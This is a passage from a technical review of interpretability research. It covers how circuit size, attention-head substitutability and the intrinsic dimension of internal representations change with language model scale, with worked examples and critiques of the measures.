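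Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between parameter count and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.72 for names and for verbs, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so only the result for years is significant. The counts are averages over all training checkpoints, including early ones at which the models could not yet do the tasks and a circuit means little. Circuit size sometimes fluctuated widely during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

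The evidence that the method stays the same in larger models is better, though it covers only the name task. Tigges and colleagues worked out the steps in the 160M model, from detecting the repeated name to favouring the other one. They then measured how much of the effect at each step went through the expected heads in models up to 2.8B. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. There were small differences, such as the larger models using heads that detect duplicate tokens, which the 160M model does not use.

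### Counts and shares

Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLPs, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so a circuit can grow in number while it shrinks as a share of the model. Suppose that in the small model ten parts each supply a tenth of some behaviour, and in the large one forty parts each supply a fortieth. An 80 per cent threshold then gives:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the model | 54 | 1,056 |
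| Parts in the circuit | 8 | 32 |
| Share of the model | 15% | 3% |

The increase from ten parts to forty does not show that the behaviour became four times as complex, because the forty might be four copies of each of the original ten, or they might include thirty new refinements. Nor does the share of parts involved show that the large model has more spare capacity, since the other thousand might all be used for other tasks.

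The same divergence appears in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the same five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. They used ACDC, a slower method that tests connections one at a time and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. The number of connections kept can be calculated from the other two columns. The last column shows how far the predicted probabilities of the circuit used to set the threshold are from the intact model's.

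| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Connections kept | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,300 | 0.50 |

From 70M to 1.4B parameters, the count rises more than fivefold and the share falls by a factor of eleven. Both follow the number of layers and heads more closely than the number of parameters, which is why the 1B model doesn't seem to fit the trend when models are ordered by parameter count.

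The most informative comparison is between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same number of layers and heads but differ in width. The wider model's circuit has about a third fewer connections, but it also matches its model less closely, with a divergence of 0.50 against 0.29, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each model size. Moving to the next threshold up or down changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, so the threshold alone could explain the difference in circuit size.

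Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted only the induction heads, which do the copying in tasks like this one, and found that their number did not grow steadily with model size. Xu found 11 heads out of 384 in Pythia-410M, and 3 out of 128 in Pythia-1B, that attend to the right earlier word at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. Lowering the cutoff to 30 gives 6 heads in the 1B model, and lowering it to 10 gives 11, so whether the two models look different or alike depends on the cutoffs used.

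Zeroing these heads stopped the copying, but the intact Pythia-1B got only 4 per cent of Xu's prompts right, and removing one random selection of heads raised that to 36 per cent. Xu got a more useful result by training six models of 51 million parameters on the same retrieval task from different random starting points. The candidate circuits had between four and six heads, and their locations varied between runs, so a difference of one or two heads between model sizes may only reflect variation between runs.

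### What five models can and cannot separate

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with words of different frequencies, using three fresh samples each time, and obtained 75 circuits. Differences between the five models accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in how well the circuits worked, and word frequency accounted for 3.4 per cent.

Parameter count may not explain the larger figure, because the models also differ in their layers and heads and in how well they do the task. The 70M model gets between 30 and 67 per cent of the prompts right, depending on word frequency, while the others get at least 92.9 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues say five models are too few to separate these influences, but they think performance on the task is probably the main one. The 160M and 1B models, whose networks of connections are about the same size, behaved similarly despite a sixfold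 difference in parameters.

Pooling the models can also create a correlation that none of them has. Within single models, the share of a model's connections that a circuit uses has an average correlation of 0.01 with the share of the circuit's connections that recur at every word frequency. Across all the circuits, the correlation is 0.96, which could be mistaken for evidence that larger circuits are more general. The pooled correlation is high mostly because both shares are high in the 70M model and low in the 1.4B model. Similarly, in 47 of the 80 comparisons between a circuit's structure and its performance, the pooled correlation disappeared or reversed within models.

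When the researchers repeated the circuit search on three fresh samples of the same kind, 68 to 73 per cent of the connections recurred every time in the 70M model, but only 21 to 27 per cent did in the 1.4B model. The circuits still worked equally well on one another's samples. So most of the connections in any one of the 1.4B circuits are each missing from at least one other circuit that works just as well.

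Bayat Makou and colleagues take this instability as a sign that larger models have more alternative routes for the same computation, which would mean that many connections could substitute for one another. That is plausible, but the instability could also come from the search itself, since there are more near-ties among 80,000 connections than among 1,324.

### The unit and the threshold

The name task in GPT-2 small shows how much the component count depends on the method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared four circuits for this task by replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations and checking how often the circuit chose the same name as the full model.

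| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns what to keep | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

All four circuits pass a test based on right answers, although their sizes differ by a factor of 25 even among those measured in connections. They mostly fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-made circuit, the share of errors it reproduced on a new set of prompts rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The number of components behind a behaviour therefore depends on whether the behaviour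 includes the model's mistakes.

The choice of performance threshold can change which of two models has the smaller circuit. Suppose model A needs 20 components to reach 80 per cent of its full performance and 30 to reach 95 per cent, while model B needs 15 and 200. Model B has the smaller circuit at 80 per cent but a much larger one at 95 per cent. Plotting performance against circuit size avoids the problem, and Zhang and colleagues do this for several other tasks.

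Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, drew such curves for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with single neurons as the unit. About 200 of the model's nearly half a million neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb almost perfectly. The circuits were about 100 times larger when the units were the coordinates of the MLPs' output vectors instead of neurons. The researchers also needed fewer neurons for the same performance when they estimated importance with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when it calculates the gradient.

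The size of the units also affects how specific a circuit is to its task and how much it varies between examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for circuits behind six tasks, first among whole heads and MLPs and then among neurons. With EAP-IG, circuits of whole components varied little between examples. At the median, 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit consisted of components that at least half of the examples used. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Circuits of neurons mattered mainly for their own task, but only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit came from neurons that at least half of the examples used.

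This weakens the case that growing circuits mean more complex behaviours. Tigges and colleagues counted whole heads and MLPs, and if most of those serve many tasks, a larger count may mostly reflect general machinery that any prompt would use. Li and Subramani also found that two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, produced circuits for the same task that overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). Comparing circuits across model sizes is therefore only meaningful if the same search method produced all of them.

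How strictly researchers test a circuit matters more in larger models. A lenient test keeps all the outgoing connections of any part in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections that recurred at every word frequency. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the lenient test than under a strict one in the 70M model, and 85 points higher in the 1.4B model. A researcher who used only the lenient test would conclude that large models need far fewer connections than they do.

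### A behaviour found only in the large model

Unlike the tasks so far, the one that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* is too hard for small models. They examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla scored 68 per cent on MMLU, while the 1B and 7B models of the same family scored 25 and 26 per cent, about what guessing gives. The 7B model reached 32 per cent when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to turn it into a letter.

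In the 70B model, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1 per cent, supplied 80 per cent of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one prompt into another carried over most of the model's performance. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output.

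The figure of 45 covers only the parts that write the answer directly, so it can't be compared with the circuit sizes above. The earlier parts that work out which option is correct are mostly missing, although Lieberum and colleagues traced some heads that carry the content of the right option to the end of the prompt. Their account of the letter heads is also incomplete. When the options were labelled A to D, they could compress the information these heads use to find the right letter into three dimensions without loss, but with random letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect.

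The larger model clearly has a working procedure that the smaller ones lack, but this is weaker evidence that the procedure needs a large model. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the smaller models lack it because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard for a network to learn.

### More places for the same number of weights

Making an ordinary model larger adds both places where a weight could be and nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) separated the two in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They could then widen a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

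Researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and counted the circuit's nonzero weights. Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also made the circuits smaller, but improved the model's predictions.

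Tigges and colleagues found that larger models use more parts per task. This is compatible with the result for sparse models, because the two studies count different things and an ordinary model gains weights as it grows. When a fixed number of weights is spread over more neurons, each neuron has fewer connections, and there is less pressure for one neuron to serve several purposes. The circuit for quotation marks needs only two neurons and one attention head, joined by nine connections. More neurons can therefore make the circuit for a single behaviour simpler, at least when training forces the weights to be sparse.

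Ordinary training doesn't apply that pressure, and circuits in an ordinary model with about the same loss were roughly 16 times larger than those in the sparse model. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits understandable when sparse models grew beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

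### Carrying an analysis from a small model to a large one

For simple tasks, a circuit found in a small model is a good guide to the kinds of components in a larger model and the order in which they work, but not to their number or location. Attention heads with the same function are in different places even in two training runs of the same model. In Pythia-160M, the heads that perform a function also change during training. One head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and others took over.

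Even the role of a familiar type of head needs rechecking. Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models with the name task by lowering the score of the wrong name. Gupta and colleagues studied the same task in the same model family and found that these heads reduce the right name's lead over the wrong one. The two studies may have picked out different heads, but a researcher who relied on the label without measuring the effect could be wrong about whether a head helps or hurts.

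Studying a small model can't reveal a procedure that the model never learned, such as the one carried out by the letter heads in Chinchilla. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show less agreement between model sizes.

One way to check an analysis of a model is to use it to predict a mistake the model will make. Gao and colleagues concluded that one of their sparse models tells nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. The same test on a much larger model would show whether that model also uses averaging, which a comparison of circuit sizes cannot show.

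## Whether one attention head can replace another

Ablation and circuit searches identify the parts a model relies on, but they give only indirect evidence about whether one part could replace another. Researchers first studied this by looking for parts with similar activations. A newer method tests replacement directly by removing one attention head and adjusting the strength of another to compensate.

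### Redundancy as correlation

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied BERT and XLNet, two language models with about 110 million parameters each. They defined a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's output vector, which gives each model 9,984 neurons. They recorded every neuron on about 44,000 tokens of text and grouped those whose activations rose and fell together or in opposite directions. They then kept one randomly chosen neuron from each group and trained simple classifiers on those neurons for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. They could drop 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's without losing accuracy.

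These figures are weak evidence of whether the models themselves would work without those neurons, because a new classifier can learn new weights for the remaining neurons, while BERT's own later layers have fixed weights. About 95 per cent of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones, and some correlation between such neurons is expected because each layer adds a little to the same running vector. Dalvi and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the larger versions, so their results can't show whether redundancy changes with model size.

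A more basic weakness of correlation is that similar parts can have different effects downstream. Suppose head A adds (10, 1) to two coordinates of the residual stream and head B adds (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if later layers read only the second coordinate, the heads have opposite effects. If A instead adds (1, 5) and B adds (1, −5), their similarity is −0.92, yet they are interchangeable for any later layer that reads only the first coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, cautions against inferring similar behaviour from similar representations for related reasons.

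For each token, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the information the head copies from it. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the keys of five other heads predict, on average, 76 per cent of the variation in a head's keys. But when the researchers rebuilt the keys and values of half the heads from those of other heads, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 9.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 4.5 in Falcon3-10B and 5.5 in Qwen3-32B. Each head kept its own queries and output weights, so replacing a whole head would be harder still.

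Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found a similar gap for whole layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer that a common similarity measure ranked as most dispensable raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the layer chosen by a test that exchanges two layers.

Garcia also compared exchanging two layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's. Copying is the stricter test because it removes one of the two computations, and it was at least as disruptive as exchanging in every case he tried. He measured disruption by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. He treats 0.1 as the point at which two layers compute meaningfully different things. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 pairs of layers stayed below that. In Qwen3-8B, the average for neighbouring layers was 1.13. Many models tolerate having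 their middle layers swapped, but these results suggest that this is poor evidence that one of those layers could replace another.

### Removing one head and adjusting another

Chen, Li and colleagues call their measure Conditional Functional Substitutability. To test whether head j can replace head i in the same layer, they run the model normally and record its predicted probabilities. They then remove head i and measure the damage as the KL divergence from the normal predictions. With head i still removed, they multiply head j's output by a range of strengths (from 0 to 3 in the image models) and keep the one that does the most to restore the predictions. The score is the share of the damage that this recovers:

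S(i→j) = 1 − (damage with i removed and j at its best strength) / (damage with i removed)

Suppose removing head i causes a divergence of 0.020. Raising head j to 1.5 times its normal strength reduces the divergence to 0.011, doubling it gives 0.006, and 2.5 times gives 0.009. The lowest divergence is 0.006, so the score is 1 − 0.006/0.020 = 0.7. The researchers repeat the search for every input and in both directions, since j may replace i better than i replaces j.

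When the effects are small, simple geometry shows what the score measures. Let u be the effect of head i on the output, and v the effect of head j. Removing i and multiplying j by α leaves an error of u − (α − 1)v. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of this error, if lengths are suitably weighted. The best α leaves

smallest squared error = ‖u‖² × (1 − cos²θ)

where θ is the angle between u and v. The score is therefore cos²θ, provided that the best α is within the range tried. So the method does measure similarity, but between the heads' effects on the output instead of their activations.

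Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose head i adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and head j subtracts 0.5. Once i is removed, switching j off restores the logit to its original value, so j counts as a perfect substitute even though it had the opposite effect. The release of suppression in the smaller Pythia models is similar. A high score means that adjusting one other head can undo most of the damage, but that head may not be able to do the same job.

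### The comparison with similarity

Chen, Li and colleagues compared their scores with older measures in an image transformer, using six heads in each of 12 layers. For each head, they ranked the five possible substitutes by score and by each older measure. The average rank correlation with their scores was −0.005 for similarity of weights, 0.009 for outputs and 0.018 for attention patterns. It was higher, at 0.24, for a standard estimate of each substitute's own importance.

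Some of this mismatch may come from the sign problem, since cosine similarity ranks a head with the opposite effect last, while the substitution score can rank it first. A fairer comparison would have used the absolute value of the cosine similarity, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their correlations. The comparison also covers only images.

In the same experiment, the best substitute head recovered 37 per cent of the damage on average when set to the best strength for each image. Substitutes chosen at random or by simpler rules recovered between 20 and 26 per cent when set the same way, so more than half of the recovery didn't depend on finding the right head.

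The average also gives a head that barely matters the same weight as one that matters a lot. Averaging the damage first and then calculating the share recovered would have given 67 per cent instead of 37, because the average divergence fell from 0.0115 to 0.0038.

### Summarising a whole layer

Chen, Li and colleagues reduce the scores for all pairs of heads in a layer to four numbers:

- The best-substitute score is the highest score that any other head in the layer achieves as a replacement, averaged over heads and inputs.
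- The two-candidate score is the same, but with only two other heads to choose from, so that layers with more heads have no advantage.
- Coverage is the smallest share of heads that the layer could keep so that every other head has a good enough substitute among them. In the image models, "good enough" means recovering half of the damage.
- Functional rank estimates how many distinct heads the layer has in effect.

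To get the functional rank, they put the scores in a table with a row and a column for each head and 1s on the diagonal. They calculate the table's singular values, which measure how much of it lies along each of several independent patterns, and convert them to shares p that add up to 1. Then

functional rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

If two heads cannot replace each other at all, the shares are both 0.5 and the rank is 2. If each recovers half of the damage from removing the other, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the rank is about 1.75. If they are perfect substitutes, the rank is 1. A head whose removal has almost no effect gets a row of zeros, which also lowers the rank, so a low rank can mean that heads are idle rather than interchangeable.

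All four numbers come from removing one head at a time. Two removed heads might need the same substitute at different strengths, so coverage doesn't show how many heads a layer could lose at once. Chen, Li and colleagues measured that in the last layer of an image model with 12 heads, by trying every possible set of heads to keep. When they kept only the best three heads for each image, the model gave the same answer as the intact model 96.9 per cent of the time, but choosing those three required knowing the intact model's output in advance.

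### Substitutes in larger models

The Qwen2.5 family shows the clearest trend with size. The head counts in the table come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the last two columns are the published shares multiplied by those counts.

| Model | Heads per layer | Best substitute | Best of two candidates | Share needed for coverage | Heads needed for coverage | Functional rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
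| 1.5B | 12 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| 3B | 16 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 23.1 | 20.8 |
| 14B | 40 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 28.0 | 25.7 |

Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to have better substitutes for each head, as well as more of them. A head in the 14B model has 39 possible substitutes and a head in the 1.5B model has 11, which gives the 14B model an advantage on the best-substitute score. The two-candidate score removes this advantage, yet it rises by about the same proportion. The better of two candidates in the 14B model is as good as the best of all 11 in the 1.5B model.

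The larger models also have more heads that the other heads cannot replace. The share of heads needed for coverage falls by a quarter, but their number and the functional rank both more than double. By this measure, the larger models have more replaceable heads and more irreplaceable ones, with the replaceable heads growing faster in number. How much faster is uncertain, because coverage is not corrected for the number of candidate heads.

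These figures come from a small sample of 32 passages of 128 tokens each, tested at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. The four models also differ in depth and width, so the trend can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

Other model families support it less well. In four image transformers with 6 to 304 million parameters, the best-substitute score rose from 0.34 to 0.60, but the two-candidate score fell from 0.34 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.37. In BERT, the best-substitute score rose from 0.01 at 4 million parameters to 0.18 at 335 million, and coverage still required 94 per cent of the heads in the largest model. Most of BERT's rise came between the two smallest models. The loss on the test text was 3.03 at 29 million parameters and 3.10 at 335 million, so prediction did not improve with the later increase in substitutability.

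### Widening and deepening a model

To separate the effects of width and depth, Chen, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, keeping the number of training tokens and the head size the same across models.

| Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Parameters | Best substitute | Best of two candidates | Share needed for coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 576 | 9 | 77M | 0.188 | 0.114 | 0.98 |
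| 12 | 768 | 12 | 124M | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 1,152 | 18 | 250M | 0.252 | 0.133 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 768 | 12 | 103M | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 768 | 12 | 167M | 0.215 | 0.133 | 0.97 |

Widening the model steadily raised the best-substitute score. Going from 12 to 18 layers barely changed the score (0.213 to 0.215) but lowered the loss more per added parameter than widening did. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that the loss can improve without a matching increase in how well heads substitute for one another. They suggest that more of the capacity added by depth may go into independent functions.

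The conclusion about loss holds, but the contrast between width and depth largely disappears when each head has only two candidates. Deepening and widening then each raise the score from 0.124 to 0.133. The uncorrected score is biased toward wider models because a wider layer has more heads to choose from, while a deeper model has the same number in each layer. The 9-layer model also scores higher than the 12-layer one, so the score does not rise or fall steadily with depth.

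The method also searches for substitutes only within the same layer. If many layers each make part of one correction, as Liu and colleagues propose, the best substitute for a head may be in a neighbouring layer. Adding layers could then create many substitutes without changing the score.

The difference in efficiency may also have a simpler cause. Deepening added 43 million parameters and widening added 126 million. Because extra parameters bring diminishing returns, the smaller addition would probably gain more per parameter regardless of how it affected the heads.

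### More heads in a model of the same size

Substitutability seems directly linked to performance in the three 124-million-parameter models that differ only in how many heads each layer's attention is divided into. The best-substitute score is 0.201 with 6 heads per layer, 0.213 with 12 and 0.258 with 24, and the loss rises slightly with each increase in the number of heads.

When each head has two candidate substitutes, the scores are 0.141, 0.124 and 0.137. The order changes, and the model with the lowest loss has the most replaceable heads. Its advantage on the original measure depends on each head having only five candidate substitutes, compared with 23 in the model with the smallest heads.

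The best and worst of the three differ in loss by 0.0073, which may be due to chance. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the losses of identical 50-million-parameter models trained from different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0027. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on far less text. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which is 0.0038 for the first paper and 0.0116 for the second. The observed difference is about twice the first figure and well below the second.

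If the gap is real, a model with many small heads may do slightly worse because each head can express less, even if overlap between heads does no harm. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) point out that a head scores every pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors whose length is the head size. For a text of n tokens, the n × n table of scores has at most as many independent rows as the head has dimensions. A head with fewer than n dimensions therefore can't produce every possible attention pattern. They trained versions of BERT-large with 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer and 336 million parameters each. These scored 90.9, 90.6 and 90.5 on a question-answering test.

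### Substitutes that the model doesn't use by itself

Attention heads have better substitutes in larger Qwen2.5 models. Gupta and colleagues found less self-repair in larger Pythia models, but the two findings are compatible because they concern different heads and different kinds of compensation.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none can react when another is removed, and self-repair has to come from later layers. Chen, Li and colleagues consider only substitutes in the same layer, which cannot take over automatically.

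Their score also leaves out self-repair, because they measure the damage from removing a head after the rest of the model has responded. Suppose the damage would be 1.0 if no other part responded. In a model that repairs itself, later layers reduce the damage to 0.4, and adjusting head j reduces it further to 0.1. In a model without self-repair, the damage stays at 1.0 until adjusting j reduces it to 0.25. The score is 0.75 in both cases, so it doesn't show which model is damaged less before j is adjusted.

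In the image model, nearly all of the recovery depended on the experimenter's choice of substitute head and strength. With the same substitute at a preset strength for every image, recovery was only 0.15 per cent. Choosing the best head for each image raised it to 12 per cent, choosing the best strength for a fixed head raised it to 22 per cent, and doing both gave the 37 per cent above. The typical head's most frequent substitute was the best one for only 31 per cent of images. Picking one of the five candidates at random would give about 29 per cent, so most heads had no regular substitute. The best substitute usually stayed the same after a slight change to an image's colours, which suggests that the choice wasn't just noise.

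The backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small need no such adjustment. The substitutes in Qwen2.5 show only that an experimenter could partly restore the intact model's predictions if they already knew them.

A model might be unable to use such substitutes because it lacks the information to choose between them. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a predictor to pick the best substitute in an image model, using what the model had computed up to that point. Its choices recovered about 22 per cent of the damage, no more than choosing by importance did. The true best substitutes recovered 32 per cent. When the predictor also received gradients, which contain information about how later layers would respond, recovery rose to 26 per cent.

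In another image model, Chen, Li and colleagues trained a small router to choose which heads in the last layer to keep for each image, using only the input to that layer. Keeping 6 of the 12 heads this way produced 45 per cent less divergence from the intact model than choosing them by importance.

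## The dimension of internal representations

Researchers look for spare capacity by recording the vectors a model computes and counting the independent directions in which those vectors vary. A model with a width of 4,096 can have up to 4,096 such directions. If its vectors vary in only 20 of them, most of the width looks removable. But this is weaker evidence than ablation, because counting directions doesn't test whether the model works without the rest.

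The count depends heavily on the method. In Pythia, one common measure barely changes as models grow, while another rises in proportion to width.

### Intrinsic dimension and effective rank

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A string coiled in a box has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the string is enough to locate any point on it.

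The usual estimators work from the distances between neighbouring points. For TwoNN, a researcher measures each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. It follows that

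share of points with a ratio above μ = μ^(−d)

In one dimension, half of the points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand should. Ratios close to 1 are therefore a sign of high dimension, and the value of d that best fits a set of ratios is

d = number of points / sum of ln μ

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.03, 1.07, 1.12 and 1.20. Their logarithms add up to 0.393, so d is 4/0.393, or about 10. With ratios of 1.015, 1.035, 1.06 and 1.10, d would be about 20. Because small differences in the ratios change d so much, real estimates need thousands of points. Some researchers fit a straight line to the sorted ratios and use its slope as d, as *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes.

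Effective rank ignores neighbours and uses the covariance matrix of all the activations. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. One common version, the entropy rank, uses the same formula as functional rank, exp(−Σ p log p), with p as each eigenvalue's share of the total. Another is

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Both equal 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and both equal the width if every direction has the same variance. A cruder method counts the directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the variance.

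These versions can give very different values. If 10 directions have a variance of 9 each and another 1,000 have a variance of 0.01 each, the participation ratio is 12, the entropy rank is 22 and the 99 per cent count is 910. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the entropy rank is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small eigenvalues.

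A curved shape can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high rank. A circle is locally one-dimensional, but it takes up two dimensions of space. A more extreme example is a curve whose coordinates are cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 500t. All 1,000 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so both effective ranks are 1,000. But t alone determines the whole vector, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. TwoNN gives the right answer only if the points are close enough together for a point's neighbours to lie on the same stretch of curve. With just 100 points, most would be about equally far apart, and the estimate would be far too high.

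### Similar estimates for small and large models

In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) estimated the dimension of internal representations in OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They used the vector of the last token in each text, drawing on more than 20 collections of text. Width doubles from each model to the next, from 1,024 to 4,096, but the estimates stayed in a similar range and were only slightly higher in the larger models. The paper describes them as being of order 10, meaning in the tens. The highest estimate across layers was mostly below 100. Of the 12 estimators the researchers tried, three gave no sensible results, and the others often gave conflicting results about how dimension changes from layer to layer.

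Later studies also found low dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reported a peak dimension between 19 and 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. This is 1 to 3 per cent of the width, but the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 open models, with widths of up to 4,096, on multiple-choice questions. The estimates ranged from 5 to 38 and did not clearly depend on model size, though larger models tended to reach their peak earlier in the stack of layers.

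*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison across model sizes, because it covers Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The test sentences were 17 words long, with 12 of the words each chosen from its own list of 50. The TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was in the tens and had no significant relation to model width, while the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance grew in proportion to width. Both results also held for ordinary text.

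Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model is good enough, its representations recover the degrees of freedom in the text. When they tied neighbouring slots together, so that each sentence involved 3 free choices instead of 12, the estimated dimension fell by about 25. Since the drop was larger than the nine choices removed, the estimate isn't a literal count of choices.

If this account is right, a flat estimate of intrinsic dimension is very weak evidence of how many features a model has, because every feature is a function of the input. A larger model might compute a thousand extra features from the same 12 choices. Its vectors would then bend into new directions, which would raise their rank, but their intrinsic dimension would stay the same because those 12 choices would still determine them.

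### What the estimators pick up

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) makes a similar argument against the estimators themselves. A layer can stretch the distances between its inputs only by a limited factor, so it cannot raise their true intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the strict mathematical sense, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because texts made of tokens produce a set of separate points. The estimators therefore cannot be measuring the true dimension, even with a constant error.

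The estimates follow the entropy of the eigenvalues from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates mostly reflect how widely the variance is spread over different directions.

This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, where the nearest-neighbour estimate and the linear count behave very differently. Part of that contrast may be between strong and weak directions, with curvature playing a smaller role than the comparison suggests, because the linear count there was the 99 per cent version, which depends mainly on weak directions. In the invented example, replacing the 1,000 weak directions with 2,000 half as strong raises that count from 910 to 1,810, while the entropy rank rises only from 22 to 23.5 and the participation ratio stays at 12.

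The estimators also underestimate high dimensions, because no practical sample fills a high-dimensional space densely enough. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, tested a nearest-neighbour estimator on 100,000 random vectors that filled all 300 dimensions, and got an estimate of 130. An estimate of 20 is well below that, so it isn't just the highest value the method can produce. But the error grows with the true dimension, so the estimates would understate any real difference between large models.

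### The effect of the chosen text

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports that the variety of final words in samples of text can reverse a comparison of their dimension estimates. In Qwen3-8B, texts ending in nouns gave higher estimates than texts ending in prepositions. Texts ending in prepositions gave higher estimates when the samples contained 25 different final words of each type, with 400 texts per word.

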